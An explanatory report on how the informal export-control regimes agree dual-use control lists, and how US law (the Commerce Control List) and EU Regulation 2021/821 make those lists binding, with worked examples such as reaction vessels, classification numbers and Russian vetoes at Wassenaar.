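# How non-binding export-control lists become national law, and whether AI findings could follow

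## The supplier groups and how they agree a list

Export controls are a government's rules on what may leave its territory and who may receive it. They usually require the exporter to get a licence before shipping. Almost everywhere, exporters need one for weapons and for many dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with civil uses as well as military or weapons uses, such as a laser, a pump or a tank for mixing chemicals. Governments publish control lists that describe the items requiring a licence, usually with technical parameters.

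Few governments draw up such a list alone. In its control list, the UK government (2025) prints a code letter beneath each entry that originated in an international agreement. C stands for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty. The other letters stand for export-control regimes, which are informal groups of states that agree common lists and export licensing guidelines without a treaty. A stands for the Australia Group, M for the Missile Technology Control Regime, N or T for the two lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and W for the Wassenaar Arrangement.

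None of these groups can oblige a state to do anything, but their lists bind firms once national or EU law copies them. A product on the British list needs an export licence, as the UK government explains in its report on strategic export controls. A company that ships it without one can face prosecution, whether the entry came from a treaty or an informal group. Before a list is copied into law, governments agree it through a separate procedure.

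### The four groups

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) dates its founding to 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device. Seven supplier states, the "London Club", responded by agreeing guidelines for nuclear exports. *The multilateral export control regimes*, a survey by Brockmann and Héau for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how the group came to keep two lists. Items on the trigger list, such as reactor equipment, require safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The dual-use list, which dates from 1992, covers industrial equipment and materials that could also help build a bomb.

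The Australia Group began as a response to the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War. In early 1984 a UN investigation found that the makers of those weapons had bought precursor chemicals, equipment and materials from several Western states. Australia called the suppliers together in 1985, and it still chairs the group and runs an informal secretariat inside its foreign ministry. The lists have since expanded to cover biological weapons.

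The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 states announced in April 1987, covers missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its best-known threshold is the ability to carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres. Members start from a strong presumption against exporting complete systems that meet it.

Wassenaar began work in 1996. It covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods and technologies, and it is where states have argued about semiconductors and quantum computers.

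The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group (2026) published their member counts used below this year, and Molnár (2026), the head of the Wassenaar secretariat, gave Wassenaar's in *General Debate Statement*. The count for the missile regime comes from *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page of the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

| Group | Founded | Members | Russia | China |
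|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 governments | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 states and the EU | Outside | Applied; stalled |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 states | Member | Applied; stalled; has agreed to apply the guidelines |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 states | Member | Applied; stalled |

China applied to join the groups in the 2000s, but its applications stalled. In a June 2026 backgrounder, SIPRI attributed this to members' worries about China's proliferation record and, over time, China's own fading interest. China's national controls now extend far beyond the groups' lists, for example to critical minerals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, lists China, Israel and Belarus among the notable arms exporters outside Wassenaar. India has joined three of the groups since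 2016 and is still seeking admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The technique is older than any of these bodies. During the Cold War, Western states coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Eastern bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its 17 members dissolved it on 31 March 1994 with no successor ready, so they agreed to keep using its lists as the basis for their national controls. Wassenaar's lists replaced them on 1 November 1996. National controls could be based on a defunct committee's lists for those two and a half years because their legal force had always come from national rules.

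### What "not binding" means

The member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted its founding document, the Initial Elements, in July 1996. The Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) reprint the document with later amendments. Under Section II.3, the decision to allow or refuse any transfer is the "sole responsibility" of each participating state, and all measures will follow national legislation and policies, on the basis of "national discretion".

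That leaves each member state to decide individual cases, so it may license a listed item for a buyer whom every other member would turn away. It also leaves each member to make the statute or regulation through which it controls the item at all.

In the paragraph after it, the members give up little. A state that refuses a licence notifies the others, but they don't have to refuse similar sales. A member that approves an essentially identical deal within three years of another's refusal only has to tell the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, and even this applies only to items on the two more sensitive tiers of the list. CoCom was stricter, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, because it had a rule against undercutting another member's refusal.

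The other groups take the same position. Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, speaking on behalf of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's chair, told the states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the group's guidelines are voluntary and work through national legislation and licensing (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). The Australia Group's chair says its members keep "sovereign control" over licensing and enforcement. The missile regime has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance, although the United States supports it with its own sanctions law.

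International lawyers would call all this a political commitment. Governments mean to keep such a promise and expect each other to do the same, but a state that breaks it owes nobody a legal remedy. It loses trust, and perhaps some of the information that the others would have shared. If a state breaches a legal commitment, normally a treaty, other states can demand a remedy, sometimes before a court. Brockmann and Héau describe the groups' guidelines, control lists and good-practice papers as "politically rather than legally binding". The drafting fits this description, using "will" for commitments to meet, exchange information and notify, where treaty drafters would ordinarily write "shall".

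Members are expected to honour their commitments even though these are political. The Wassenaar Arrangement admits only states that maintain fully effective export controls, and it describes its members as controlling the items on the agreed lists. A state that joined and then ignored the lists would break no law, but it would no longer meet the condition for admission.

Some binding international law also supports the lists. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, requires every state to have domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on exports of specially designed nuclear equipment, though, as Tropepi noted, that article covers neither technology nor dual-use equipment. Neither instrument gives a complete list of what to control, so the informal lists provide that detail. In 2010 the treaty's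 members encouraged each other to use multilaterally agreed guidelines when writing national rules. Wassenaar has less of this legal support because Resolution 1540 does not cover conventional arms.

States with no vote on the lists also use them. Albania and Montenegro declared in 2025 that they would adhere to the Australia Group's rules without joining, the first to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. Molnár calls Wassenaar's lists a "public good" and reports regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside the group.

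### One entry: the chemical reaction vessel

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026), in the version of 12 March 2026, opens with reaction vessels, the tanks in which a manufacturer makes chemicals react. A vessel has to meet two conditions to fall under the entry. Its total internal volume must be greater than 0.1 cubic metres (100 litres) and less than 20 cubic metres (20,000 litres). And all the surfaces that touch the chemicals must consist of materials from this list:

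- nickel, or alloys with more than 40% nickel by weight
- alloys with more than 25% nickel and 20% chromium by weight
- fluoropolymers, which are plastics or rubbers with more than 35% fluorine by weight
- glass, including glass linings and enamel
- tantalum or tantalum alloys
- titanium or titanium alloys
- zirconium or zirconium alloys
- niobium or niobium alloys

Each of these figures and materials is a parameter, a measurable property that puts an item inside or outside the control. A glass-lined reactor of 2,000 litres is controlled, but the same reactor made from a common stainless steel with about 10% nickel is not. A glass vessel of exactly 100 litres is also outside the control, because the entry starts above 0.1 cubic metres. A sales engineer or a customs officer can settle the question with a drawing and a materials certificate, without knowing what the buyer plans to do with the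 item.

Governments worry about the production of nerve agents, which no one can measure on a tank in a warehouse, so the parameters rely on a measurable proxy, resistance to corrosion. Weapons makers need it, but makers of drugs or pesticides often need it just as much. The entry includes no reasons for its volume limits. Presumably the lower limit exempts laboratory glassware and the upper one exempts very large industrial plant.

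Much of the surrounding text deals with attempts to design around the entry's precise limits. Interchangeable gaskets, seals and screws do not count towards the "all surfaces" condition, so an exporter cannot remove a reactor from control by fitting a rubber ring of unlisted material. A listed vessel inside a larger unlisted machine should also stay controlled if it is the machine's principal element and the buyer could feasibly take it out. A whole plant designed to make a warfare agent or a listed precursor is meant to stay under control at any scale. The entry also covers agitators (stirring equipment) designed for these vessels and tantalum repair kits for glass-lined ones.

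A closing statement, however, exempts equipment if the exporter shows that it is specially designed for civil uses, such as food processing or water purification, and that its design makes it unsuitable for handling warfare agents or their precursors.

Storage tanks have the same 100-litre minimum but no maximum. Heat exchangers are covered if their surface area is between 0.15 and 20 square metres, and the materials listed for them include graphite and silicon carbide. The controls also cover technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, with exceptions for basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain.

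The document is written for governments. One note advises that "governments should weigh" quantity, value and know-how when they judge whether a component is the principal element of a machine. The section on technology applies "to the extent permitted by national legislation". The document sets up no licensing office and defines no offence or penalty, so a state that wants to enforce the entry has to provide these itself.

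A list also fails to cover some dangerous exports. An exporter might know, for example, that an 80-litre glass reactor, well below the threshold, is going to a laboratory that is working on nerve agents. Governments deal with such cases through a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines have a paragraph on catch-all controls, and Wassenaar's members have adopted a statement of understanding on non-listed dual-use items. Catch-all controls depend on facts about the buyer, which are harder to get than facts about the equipment, and that is a large part of why governments agree lists at all.

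### From proposal to published text

A member government proposes each entry, and may already have the control in its own law. The Netherlands announced national controls on advanced chip-making equipment in March 2023 and said it would also propose them to Wassenaar.

The draft then goes to technical specialists. At Wassenaar, an Experts Group handles the lists and a General Working Group handles policy, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a Technical Experts Group, and the Australia Group's experts meet during the annual plenary, the full meeting of members. Wassenaar's experts also stay in informal contact with their counterparts in the nuclear and missile groups, which is useful because the same machine tool or alloy is often relevant to all of them.

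Most of the changes these specialists produce are very small. In 2025 the Nuclear Suppliers Group lowered the outlet temperatures in its entry on turboexpanders, a kind of gas-cooling turbine, to match the machines' actual operating temperatures, and added helium to the gases covered. In 2023 the Australia Group agreed to add a "minimum detection limit" to its control on toxic gas monitors. The current text sets that limit at less than 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre for monitors that can detect warfare agents or listed precursors. It defines the limit as the lowest concentration that gives a signal more than three times the standard deviation of the instrument's reading on a blank sample. Without that definition, two manufacturers could test the same monitor in good faith and get different results.

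Once the experts have a text, the members must accept it by consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects. The plenary, which meets once a year, normally adopts it. The Australia Group can also act faster through a silent approval procedure, under which a text passes unless a participant objects by the deadline. It used this procedure to adopt the controls on the tantalum repair kits in its reaction-vessel entry, after a meeting held between plenaries in February 2017.

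Once members agree on changes, the groups publish them. Wassenaar posts its revised lists on its website every year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does the same after each plenary and then, every third year, sends the accumulated changes to the International Atomic Energy Agency for official publication, most recently on 21 April 2026. Each member government chooses whether to act on the yearly notice or wait for the agency's document, so members may act on the same agreed changes at different times.

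Adding a new technology to Wassenaar's list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

### One objection is enough

Because the groups decide by consensus, any member can veto a change to the lists or the admission of a new member. Italy blocked India from joining the missile regime in October 2015, then allowed it to join the following June after the two governments reached a deal.

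Russia, which sits in three of the four groups, has used the veto far more widely since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Brockmann and Héau found that in 2023 it blocked agreement on chairs and public statements. The nuclear and missile groups both failed, for the second year running, to agree a statement after their plenaries. Russia accepted so few countries as chair that Brazil chaired both groups for much of the same period.

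Russia reportedly blocked American proposals at Wassenaar to control certain quantum technologies. The Dutch trade minister expected the chip-equipment proposal to be blocked too. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from its 2026 yearbook, a Russian veto stopped Wassenaar from agreeing several additions to its control lists in 2025.

Wassenaar publishes no record of who objected to what. For the quantum case, Brockmann and Héau rely on remarks at a public event by Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, who was not a neutral witness. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) covers only what members agreed. Still, the American, Dutch and SIPRI accounts all point to the same explanation, and the pattern of which proposals passed is consistent with it.

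At the plenary of 3–4 December 2025, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They deleted controls on certain temperature sensors and on underwater vision and light systems, which they judged no longer had military significance. These were useful updates, but there was no sign of the quantum or advanced-chip entries that Western members had wanted. The blockage is only partial, since in 2023 the group added new controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components. Deletions also need consensus, so Russia must have accepted the removal of the obsolete entries.

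Russia is only part of the explanation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes occasional Russian obstruction as a standing feature of Wassenaar, and SIPRI notes that negotiating an addition can be slow even when nobody vetoes it. The pandemic prevented the group from holding plenaries in 2020 and 2021; the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes that year's meeting as the first since 2019. The United States, long the leading member, has also reduced its involvement. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

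The Australia Group, which works by consensus and does not include Russia, offers a rough comparison. Its plenary in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026 agreed a public statement without apparent difficulty, including several paragraphs critical of Russia, and the chair reported further updates to the common lists. Participants also discussed artificial intelligence and noted its benefits and risks, but the chair announced no entry on it. Agreement seems easier without Russia, the most frequent objector, but its absence does not make the group quick to list a technology that its experts are still working out how to describe.

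Wassenaar scheduled its next plenary, which marks its thirtieth anniversary, for December 2026 in Vienna. SIPRI credits the group with giving states a place to work through controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Although the proposals failed at Wassenaar, a growing number of governments, along with the EU, have since written such controls into their own law without waiting for Russia to agree.

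## The United States: from agreed entry to the Commerce Control List

In the United States, the Commerce Department is mainly responsible for turning agreed entries into law, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress passed the act to replace a 1979 law that had lapsed in 2001, which presidents had since kept in effect by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year.

The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and some military ones. They include the Commerce Control List, which contains both regime entries and controls that the United States has added on its own. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. The Commerce list covers only part of what the four groups agree to control, because the State Department keeps a separate list for most weapons and the Nuclear Regulatory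 Commission licenses exports of reactors and nuclear material.

### The statute and its penalties

The Act is now part of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*). It directs the President to control exports of items under American jurisdiction and their reexport from one foreign country to another. The Secretary of Commerce does most of this on the President's behalf. Under section 4813 of that title, the Secretary "shall establish and maintain" a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorised exports of them and require licences.

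Congress also set out a policy that leans towards acting with other countries. It stated that export controls "should be coordinated with the multilateral export control regimes" and that multilateral controls are the most effective. It considered controls that the United States imposes alone on widely available goods generally less effective, so the government should use them only to protect specific American interests. Congress also listed carrying out "obligations and commitments" under international arrangements as a purpose of export control, and it named the regimes as a group among those arrangements.

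The penalties apply to violations of the regulations as they stand at the time, so Congress doesn't have to vote again when the list changes. Section 4819 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to do anything the EAR prohibit, and the EAR prohibit exporting a listed item without any licence it requires. If Australia Group experts adjust a volume limit for chemical tanks, the new limit becomes part of the definition of a federal crime only once BIS has copied it into the EAR.

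Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties don't require wilfulness, so even an honest mistake about the lining of a tank can lead to one. Congress set the civil maximum at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have since raised the fixed sum to $374,474, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. For a $1 million shipment, the maximum would be $2 million.

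That fixed sum did not rise in 2026. The law ties each year's adjustment to the October consumer price index, and the 2025 government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing that month's figure. The White House budget office therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) mentions pending legislation that could raise fines further.

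Commerce can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting controlled items. After a criminal conviction, it can bar the offender from exporting anything, listed or not, for up to ten years. For a manufacturer that depends on foreign sales, losing export rights could easily cost more than the fine.

### Whether Commerce has to adopt an entry

The Act requires Commerce to keep a control list but does not require it to adopt any particular regime entry. Congress left the list's contents to the executive branch.

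The Act's general language seems too loose to create a duty to adopt agreed entries. A lawyer could argue that the President "shall control" exports to carry out the Act's policy, that this policy includes honouring commitments to the regimes, and that leaving out an agreed entry would therefore defeat something Congress asked for. But Congress specified no regime, entry or deadline. Under the same statement of policy, the government is to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the economy, and only to the extent necessary. The statement also calls for taking part in multilateral agreements on items "consistent with the policy of the United States". A Secretary who declined to copy an entry could rely on any of these passages.

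In 1990, Congress amended the 1979 export control law to require Commerce to include in its control list all the dual-use items in the missile regime's annex. The 2018 Act repealed that requirement along with nearly all the rest of the 1979 law and contains no equivalent. The Act's firm duty concerning the regimes' lists runs in the opposite direction, with section 1758 requiring the State Department to propose certain American controls to the regimes.

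In practice, BIS treats adoption as something the United States owes its partners. When it implements Wassenaar changes, it describes the country as having "committed to controlling for export all items" on the group's lists. It also argues that American companies should face the same rules as competitors in other member states. Neither reason legally obliges the United States to copy the list faithfully.

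### From the plenary to the Federal Register

American officials already know the text they start with, because the group could not adopt it until the United States had accepted it. The Act requires Commerce to consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy on the control list. Senior officials from these departments and the intelligence community also review and approve the procedure for amending the list and the criteria for adding and removing items.

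BIS then drafts the American text. Much of this is transcription, but it has to fit a list with its own numbering and defined terms. BIS also has to decide what the regime's text leaves open, such as which destinations will require a licence for the item and which standing licence exceptions will apply.

Section 4821 of the U.S. Code requires the President to notify the Senate banking committee and the House foreign affairs committee before the amendment is published, and to explain its intent and rationale. The provision does not give the committees a vote.

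The last step is publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. A rule has a preamble, in which the agency explains the rule, followed by line-by-line amendments to the regulations. It also gives an effective date, which for these rules is often the day of publication. From then on, exporters must comply with the American text, even where it differs from the regime's own document.

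### A Wassenaar rule in detail

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) is a typical example. The bureau published it on 24 February 2023, about fourteen months after the plenary whose decisions it adopts, and most of it took effect the same day. It revises sixteen entries on the Commerce Control List and removes one.

Several of the changes loosen controls. Wassenaar's members dropped fluorinated silicone fluids from their list after market research showed that countries outside the group had learned to make them over two decades, and BIS did the same. The fluids became "EAR99", the label for items that the EAR cover but the Commerce Control List doesn't describe, which seldom need a licence. BIS also raised the power threshold for controlling one type of semiconductor laser from 15 to 25 watts, because non-members already sold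 stronger ones. It also deleted a control on data about four manufacturing processes. The parameters had not changed since 1996, and makers of golf clubs and cars now used the processes routinely.

Other changes tighten the rules. An entry on manufacturing equipment had covered machines specially designed to make particular gas turbine parts, such as blades. It now covers additive-manufacturing equipment designed for superalloys, the heat-resistant metals that turbine makers use, whatever part the equipment makes. BIS said the change reflected advances in manufacturing methods.

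The threshold for computers rose from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure of processing speed that adjusts for the type of processor. Members expected ordinary business servers to pass the old limit soon, and thought the new one would last a few years. A separate 1997 law delayed the change in the United States by a few weeks, because it requires the President to report to Congress 60 days before raising the level above which computers need a licence for certain countries. Commerce sent the report on 13 January, so the new threshold applied from 14 March.

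BIS included some purely American changes in the same document. It relaxed the rules on deemed exports, which occur when someone inside the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. For nationals of the friendlier of two groups of countries, companies could now share technology for developing and producing computers of up to 175 weighted teraflops without a licence, up from 40. Industry groups had recommended the new levels in consultation with BIS. The agency also deleted an obsolete entry on steel helmets, which since 2014 had contained only a note on the control's new location. It also corrected the power limit in an electronics entry to 48.45 decibel-milliwatts, because two swapped digits had made the legal limit 48.54 until that February.

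An exporter reading the regulations can't tell which entries were agreed in Vienna and which originated in Washington, though the preamble gives a fair idea. Both kinds have the same legal force.

### Final without notice and comment

Federal agencies cannot usually make binding rules this way. The Administrative Procedure Act, which has governed their rulemaking since 1946, normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. The final rule usually cannot take effect until at least 30 days after it is published. A company that thinks the agency skipped a step can ask a court to set the rule aside.

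Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act removes these requirements for almost everything done under the Act. BIS cites the section in its rules, including one published on 19 October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The exemption also covers the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on judicial review, so exporters can challenge less in court. Congress kept the ordinary protections for civil penalties, so Commerce must give a company notice and the chance of a hearing on the record before fining it.

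The exemption has a reasonable case when a rule copies a regime's list. More than forty governments have already agreed on the text, and a company's comment could change it only if the United States were willing to depart from that agreement. A long comment period on a new control would also let buyers see what to order before the licence requirement began. But affected companies have no right to be heard when the text becomes binding on them. They have to give their views earlier, for instance through the technical advisory committees that the Act directs Commerce to appoint.

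BIS sometimes still asks for comments. Its rule on Wassenaar's 2022 decisions took effect on 18 October 2023 as an "interim final rule", which binds immediately while the agency considers changes. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual Use Export Controls Updated* notes that BIS invited comments until 4 December on whether one of the licence exceptions should remain available. The agency can also stop a rule quickly. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) lists the "Affiliates Rule" among recent developments. BIS published that rule, which covers companies owned by blacklisted firms, and then paused it.

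### Reading a classification number

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character Export Control Classification Number. The number for the chemical reaction vessel is 2B350. The 2 stands for materials processing, one of ten categories that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace and propulsion (9). The B stands for equipment for production, testing or inspection. The other letters are A for finished systems and components, C for materials, D for software and E for technology.

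The digit after the letter shows the main reason for the control, and this is where the four regimes are visible in American law.

| Digit after the letter | Reason for control | Regime | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | National security (NS) | Wassenaar Arrangement | 6A005, lasers |
| 1 | Missile technology (MT) | Missile Technology Control Regime | 9A101, certain jet engines |
| 2 | Nuclear nonproliferation (NP) | Nuclear Suppliers Group | 2A225, crucibles for molten nuclear metals |
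| 3 | Chemical and biological weapons (CB) | Australia Group | 2B350, reaction vessels |

In December 2024 BIS added dipropylamine, a compound used in making chemical weapons precursors, to entry 1C350, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chembio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024). In the entry number, the C means that the item is a material, and the 3 means that the control comes from the Australia Group, whose members had agreed to control the compound in 2023.

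The digits don't match the regimes perfectly. One entry can have several reasons for control. A precise machine tool, for example, may be controlled for both national security and nuclear reasons. A 6 after the letter marks military items, many of them from Wassenaar's munitions list. A 9 usually means the United States controls the item for reasons of its own, such as anti-terrorism.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its destination as well as its classification. For each reason for control, the entry lists a column of the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for every country. An X where the row and column meet means the exporter needs a licence, unless an exception applies.

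BIS also uses these columns to give regime membership legal effect, but unevenly. Under the column for most chemical equipment, exports to Australia Group members need no licence. The same is true for Nuclear Suppliers Group members under the main nuclear column. Missile technology needs a licence for every destination except Canada, so belonging to the missile regime does not in itself exempt a country on the chart. National security has a strict column, which also exempts only Canada, and a milder one, which exempts a group of countries called A:1.

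BIS decides which column applies to an item, and it can change that decision without any change to the regime's text. It recently moved certain commercial drones, which fly for less than an hour and can cope with strong gusts, from the strict national security column to the milder one. They therefore no longer need a licence for countries in A:1, which the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Updates Export Controls for Certain UAVs* describes as the Wassenaar members. BIS made the change to further an executive order promoting the American drone industry. The United States also chooses which countries are in A:1. Russia belongs to Wassenaar, but BIS leaves it out of the group and since 2022 has required a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List there.

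### The reaction vessel, and a crucible

Suppose a company in Ohio makes 2,000-litre glass-lined reactors and has orders from two drug manufacturers, one in India and one in Brazil. India joined the Australia Group in 2018, but Brazil is not a member.

The company first has to classify the reactor. Entry 2B350 repeats the Australia Group's description, including its volume limits and list of materials, so the reactor falls under it.

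The entry gives two reasons for control: chemical and biological weapons, under the chart's second column for that reason, and anti-terrorism, which affects only a handful of countries. India's row has no X under either column, so the company can ship the reactor there without a licence and declares "no license required" on the export filing. Brazil's row has an X under the chemical and biological weapons column, so the company needs a licence to ship there.

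The company might then look for an exception. The EAR have one for low-value shipments and another for less sensitive destinations, but the entry rules out both for this equipment. The company therefore has to apply to BIS for a licence, which is all that the X on the chart requires. BIS can consult the other departments, and they consider whether the reactor would make a material contribution to a chemical or biological weapons programme. For an established drug manufacturer, BIS may well grant the licence, perhaps with conditions.

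The Indian sale would still need a licence if the exporter knew that the buyer would use the item to make chemical or biological weapons, because the American catch-all rules cover any item sold to any country for that use.

The answers for Brazil and India are reversed for a nuclear dual-use item. Entry 2A225 covers crucibles that can hold molten uranium or plutonium, including 50-millilitre to 2-litre crucibles made of tantalum at least 99.9% pure. The description comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, and the entry refers the exporter to the main nuclear column. Brazil belongs to that group and India does not.

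| Item | To India | To Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000-litre glass-lined reactor (2B350) | No licence | Licence |
| 1-litre pure tantalum crucible (2A225) | Licence | No licence |

This pattern results from which informal groups the two buyers' governments have joined, and from BIS's decision to take that membership into account, not from anything about the buyers.

### Section 1758: from Washington to the regimes

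Section 1758 of the Act, which is section 4817 of the U.S. Code, deals with technologies that no regime has listed yet. It requires the President to run a continuing process, across several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls don't cover.

The officials who identify technologies under section 1758 draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investment and an advisory committee of outside experts. They have to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would slow its spread. The process must also include public notice and comment, which an entry copied from Wassenaar can do without. This safeguard is limited, because BIS can still impose controls under its general powers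 without consulting anyone.

Once the government has identified a technology, Commerce must set appropriate controls. It has some freedom over how strict they are, but it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo. An arms embargo counts, so this includes China. Congress allowed some exceptions. For example, Commerce need not require a licence when a company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers, or when a company contributes to an industry standard.

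The State Department must then propose the technology to the relevant regime. If the regime has not added it within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine" whether national security still justifies controlling it unilaterally. The control doesn't expire at that point and the provision doesn't require a review, so an American control that the regimes never adopt can stay in force indefinitely. Three years is not long for the regimes, since a new Wassenaar entry can take that long to agree.

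In 2012, six years before section 1758 was enacted, BIS created a temporary series of classification numbers, 0Y521, for previously uncontrolled items that offered a significant military or intelligence advantage. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, BIS could impose these controls alone as long as the government worked to make them multilateral within three years, and section 1758 essentially wrote this process into statute. The 2012 version had a stricter time limit, since an item stayed in the series for only a year unless BIS renewed it.

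BIS has also used the section 1758 label for technologies that a regime had already agreed to control. At the December 2021 plenary, Wassenaar's members agreed controls on four items that met the section's criteria: gallium oxide and diamond for high-performance semiconductors, software for designing chips with an advanced type of transistor, and a combustion technology for engines. BIS separated these four from the larger package and adopted the controls on them in August 2022, six months before the rest, as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. For these items, section 1758 mainly sped up US adoption of an ordinary Wassenaar decision.

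Automated peptide synthesizers, machines that assemble short proteins, came closer to the route that Congress described, because an American concern went to an informal group and became an agreed entry before it became American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on controlling the machines under section 1758 in September 2022. The Australia Group agreed on a control in 2024, on the grounds that newer machines were faster and could build chains of more than 100 amino acids, long enough for some toxins. BIS added the control to American law that December in *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024).

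Because of the deadlock at Wassenaar, quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment could not reach the Commerce Control List through an agreed entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), published that September, instead added controls matching those partner governments had already adopted in their own law.

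## The European Union: from agreed entry to Annex I

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* sets the EU's rules on dual-use exports. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where the national governments sit, adopted it in May 2021 to replace a 2009 regulation. Its Annex I is the common list of dual-use items and serves the same purpose as the Commerce Control List in the United States.

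An EU regulation binds companies without any national legislation. The last article of this one makes it "directly applicable in all Member States". A directive, the other main kind of EU law, sets a result that governments must reach and leaves each of them to pass its own law. When an entry in Annex I changes, the new text therefore applies to a pump maker in Finland and one in Portugal on the same day, without a vote in either country's parliament.

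The EU legislates on export controls because trade with non-EU countries is one of its own powers. A shared list is also practical, because most dual-use items move freely between member states. If each state kept its own list, a buyer could order through the state with the shortest one.

### One list, 27 licensing systems

Article 3 requires an authorisation, the EU's word for a licence, to export any item in Annex I. "Export" includes emailing software or technology to someone outside the EU, putting it online for them, or describing the technology over the phone.

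National authorities issue these licences, not the Commission, the EU's executive. A company applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, and the licence is valid throughout the EU. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of all goods the EU sold to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

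EU law limits the national authorities' freedom. They must take into account the commitments that their state and the EU have accepted as members of the regimes. Before granting a licence, they must also check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale, and consult that state if it has. They can still approve the sale, but they must explain the decision to the other member states and the Commission. Wassenaar members are only expected to report such an approval after the event.

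Each member state also sets its own penalties under Article 25, which requires them to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The regulation specifies no fines or prison terms, unlike American law, which sets a maximum of 20 years in prison. Companies in different member states can therefore face different punishments for breaking the same rule.

### Controls on items outside Annex I

Article 4 is the EU's catch-all control. It covers unlisted items that may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. If the authority tells the exporter that an item may be meant for such a use, the exporter needs an authorisation. An exporter who already knows of the use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation.

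Each member state decides whether exporters need an authorisation when they merely have grounds for suspecting one of these uses. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), published in May, shows that 15 member states require one, and that Belgium requires one in Flanders and Wallonia. The other 11, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, do not.

The 80-litre glass reactor is too small for the Australia Group's entry, but a Swedish maker with reason to suspect that the buyer is working on nerve agents still needs a licence to export it. A German maker with the same suspicion does not need a licence under Article 4 until the German authority requires one, though it must alert the authority once it knows that the reactor is for nerve agent work.

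Member states can also add whole categories of items. Article 9 lets a state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the state may use a national control list to do so. It must notify the Commission and the other states without delay and give its precise reasons. The Commission then publishes a compilation of the national lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the compilation published in July includes entries from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. These entries use Annex I's definitions and, unless they state otherwise, cover exports to every destination outside the EU.

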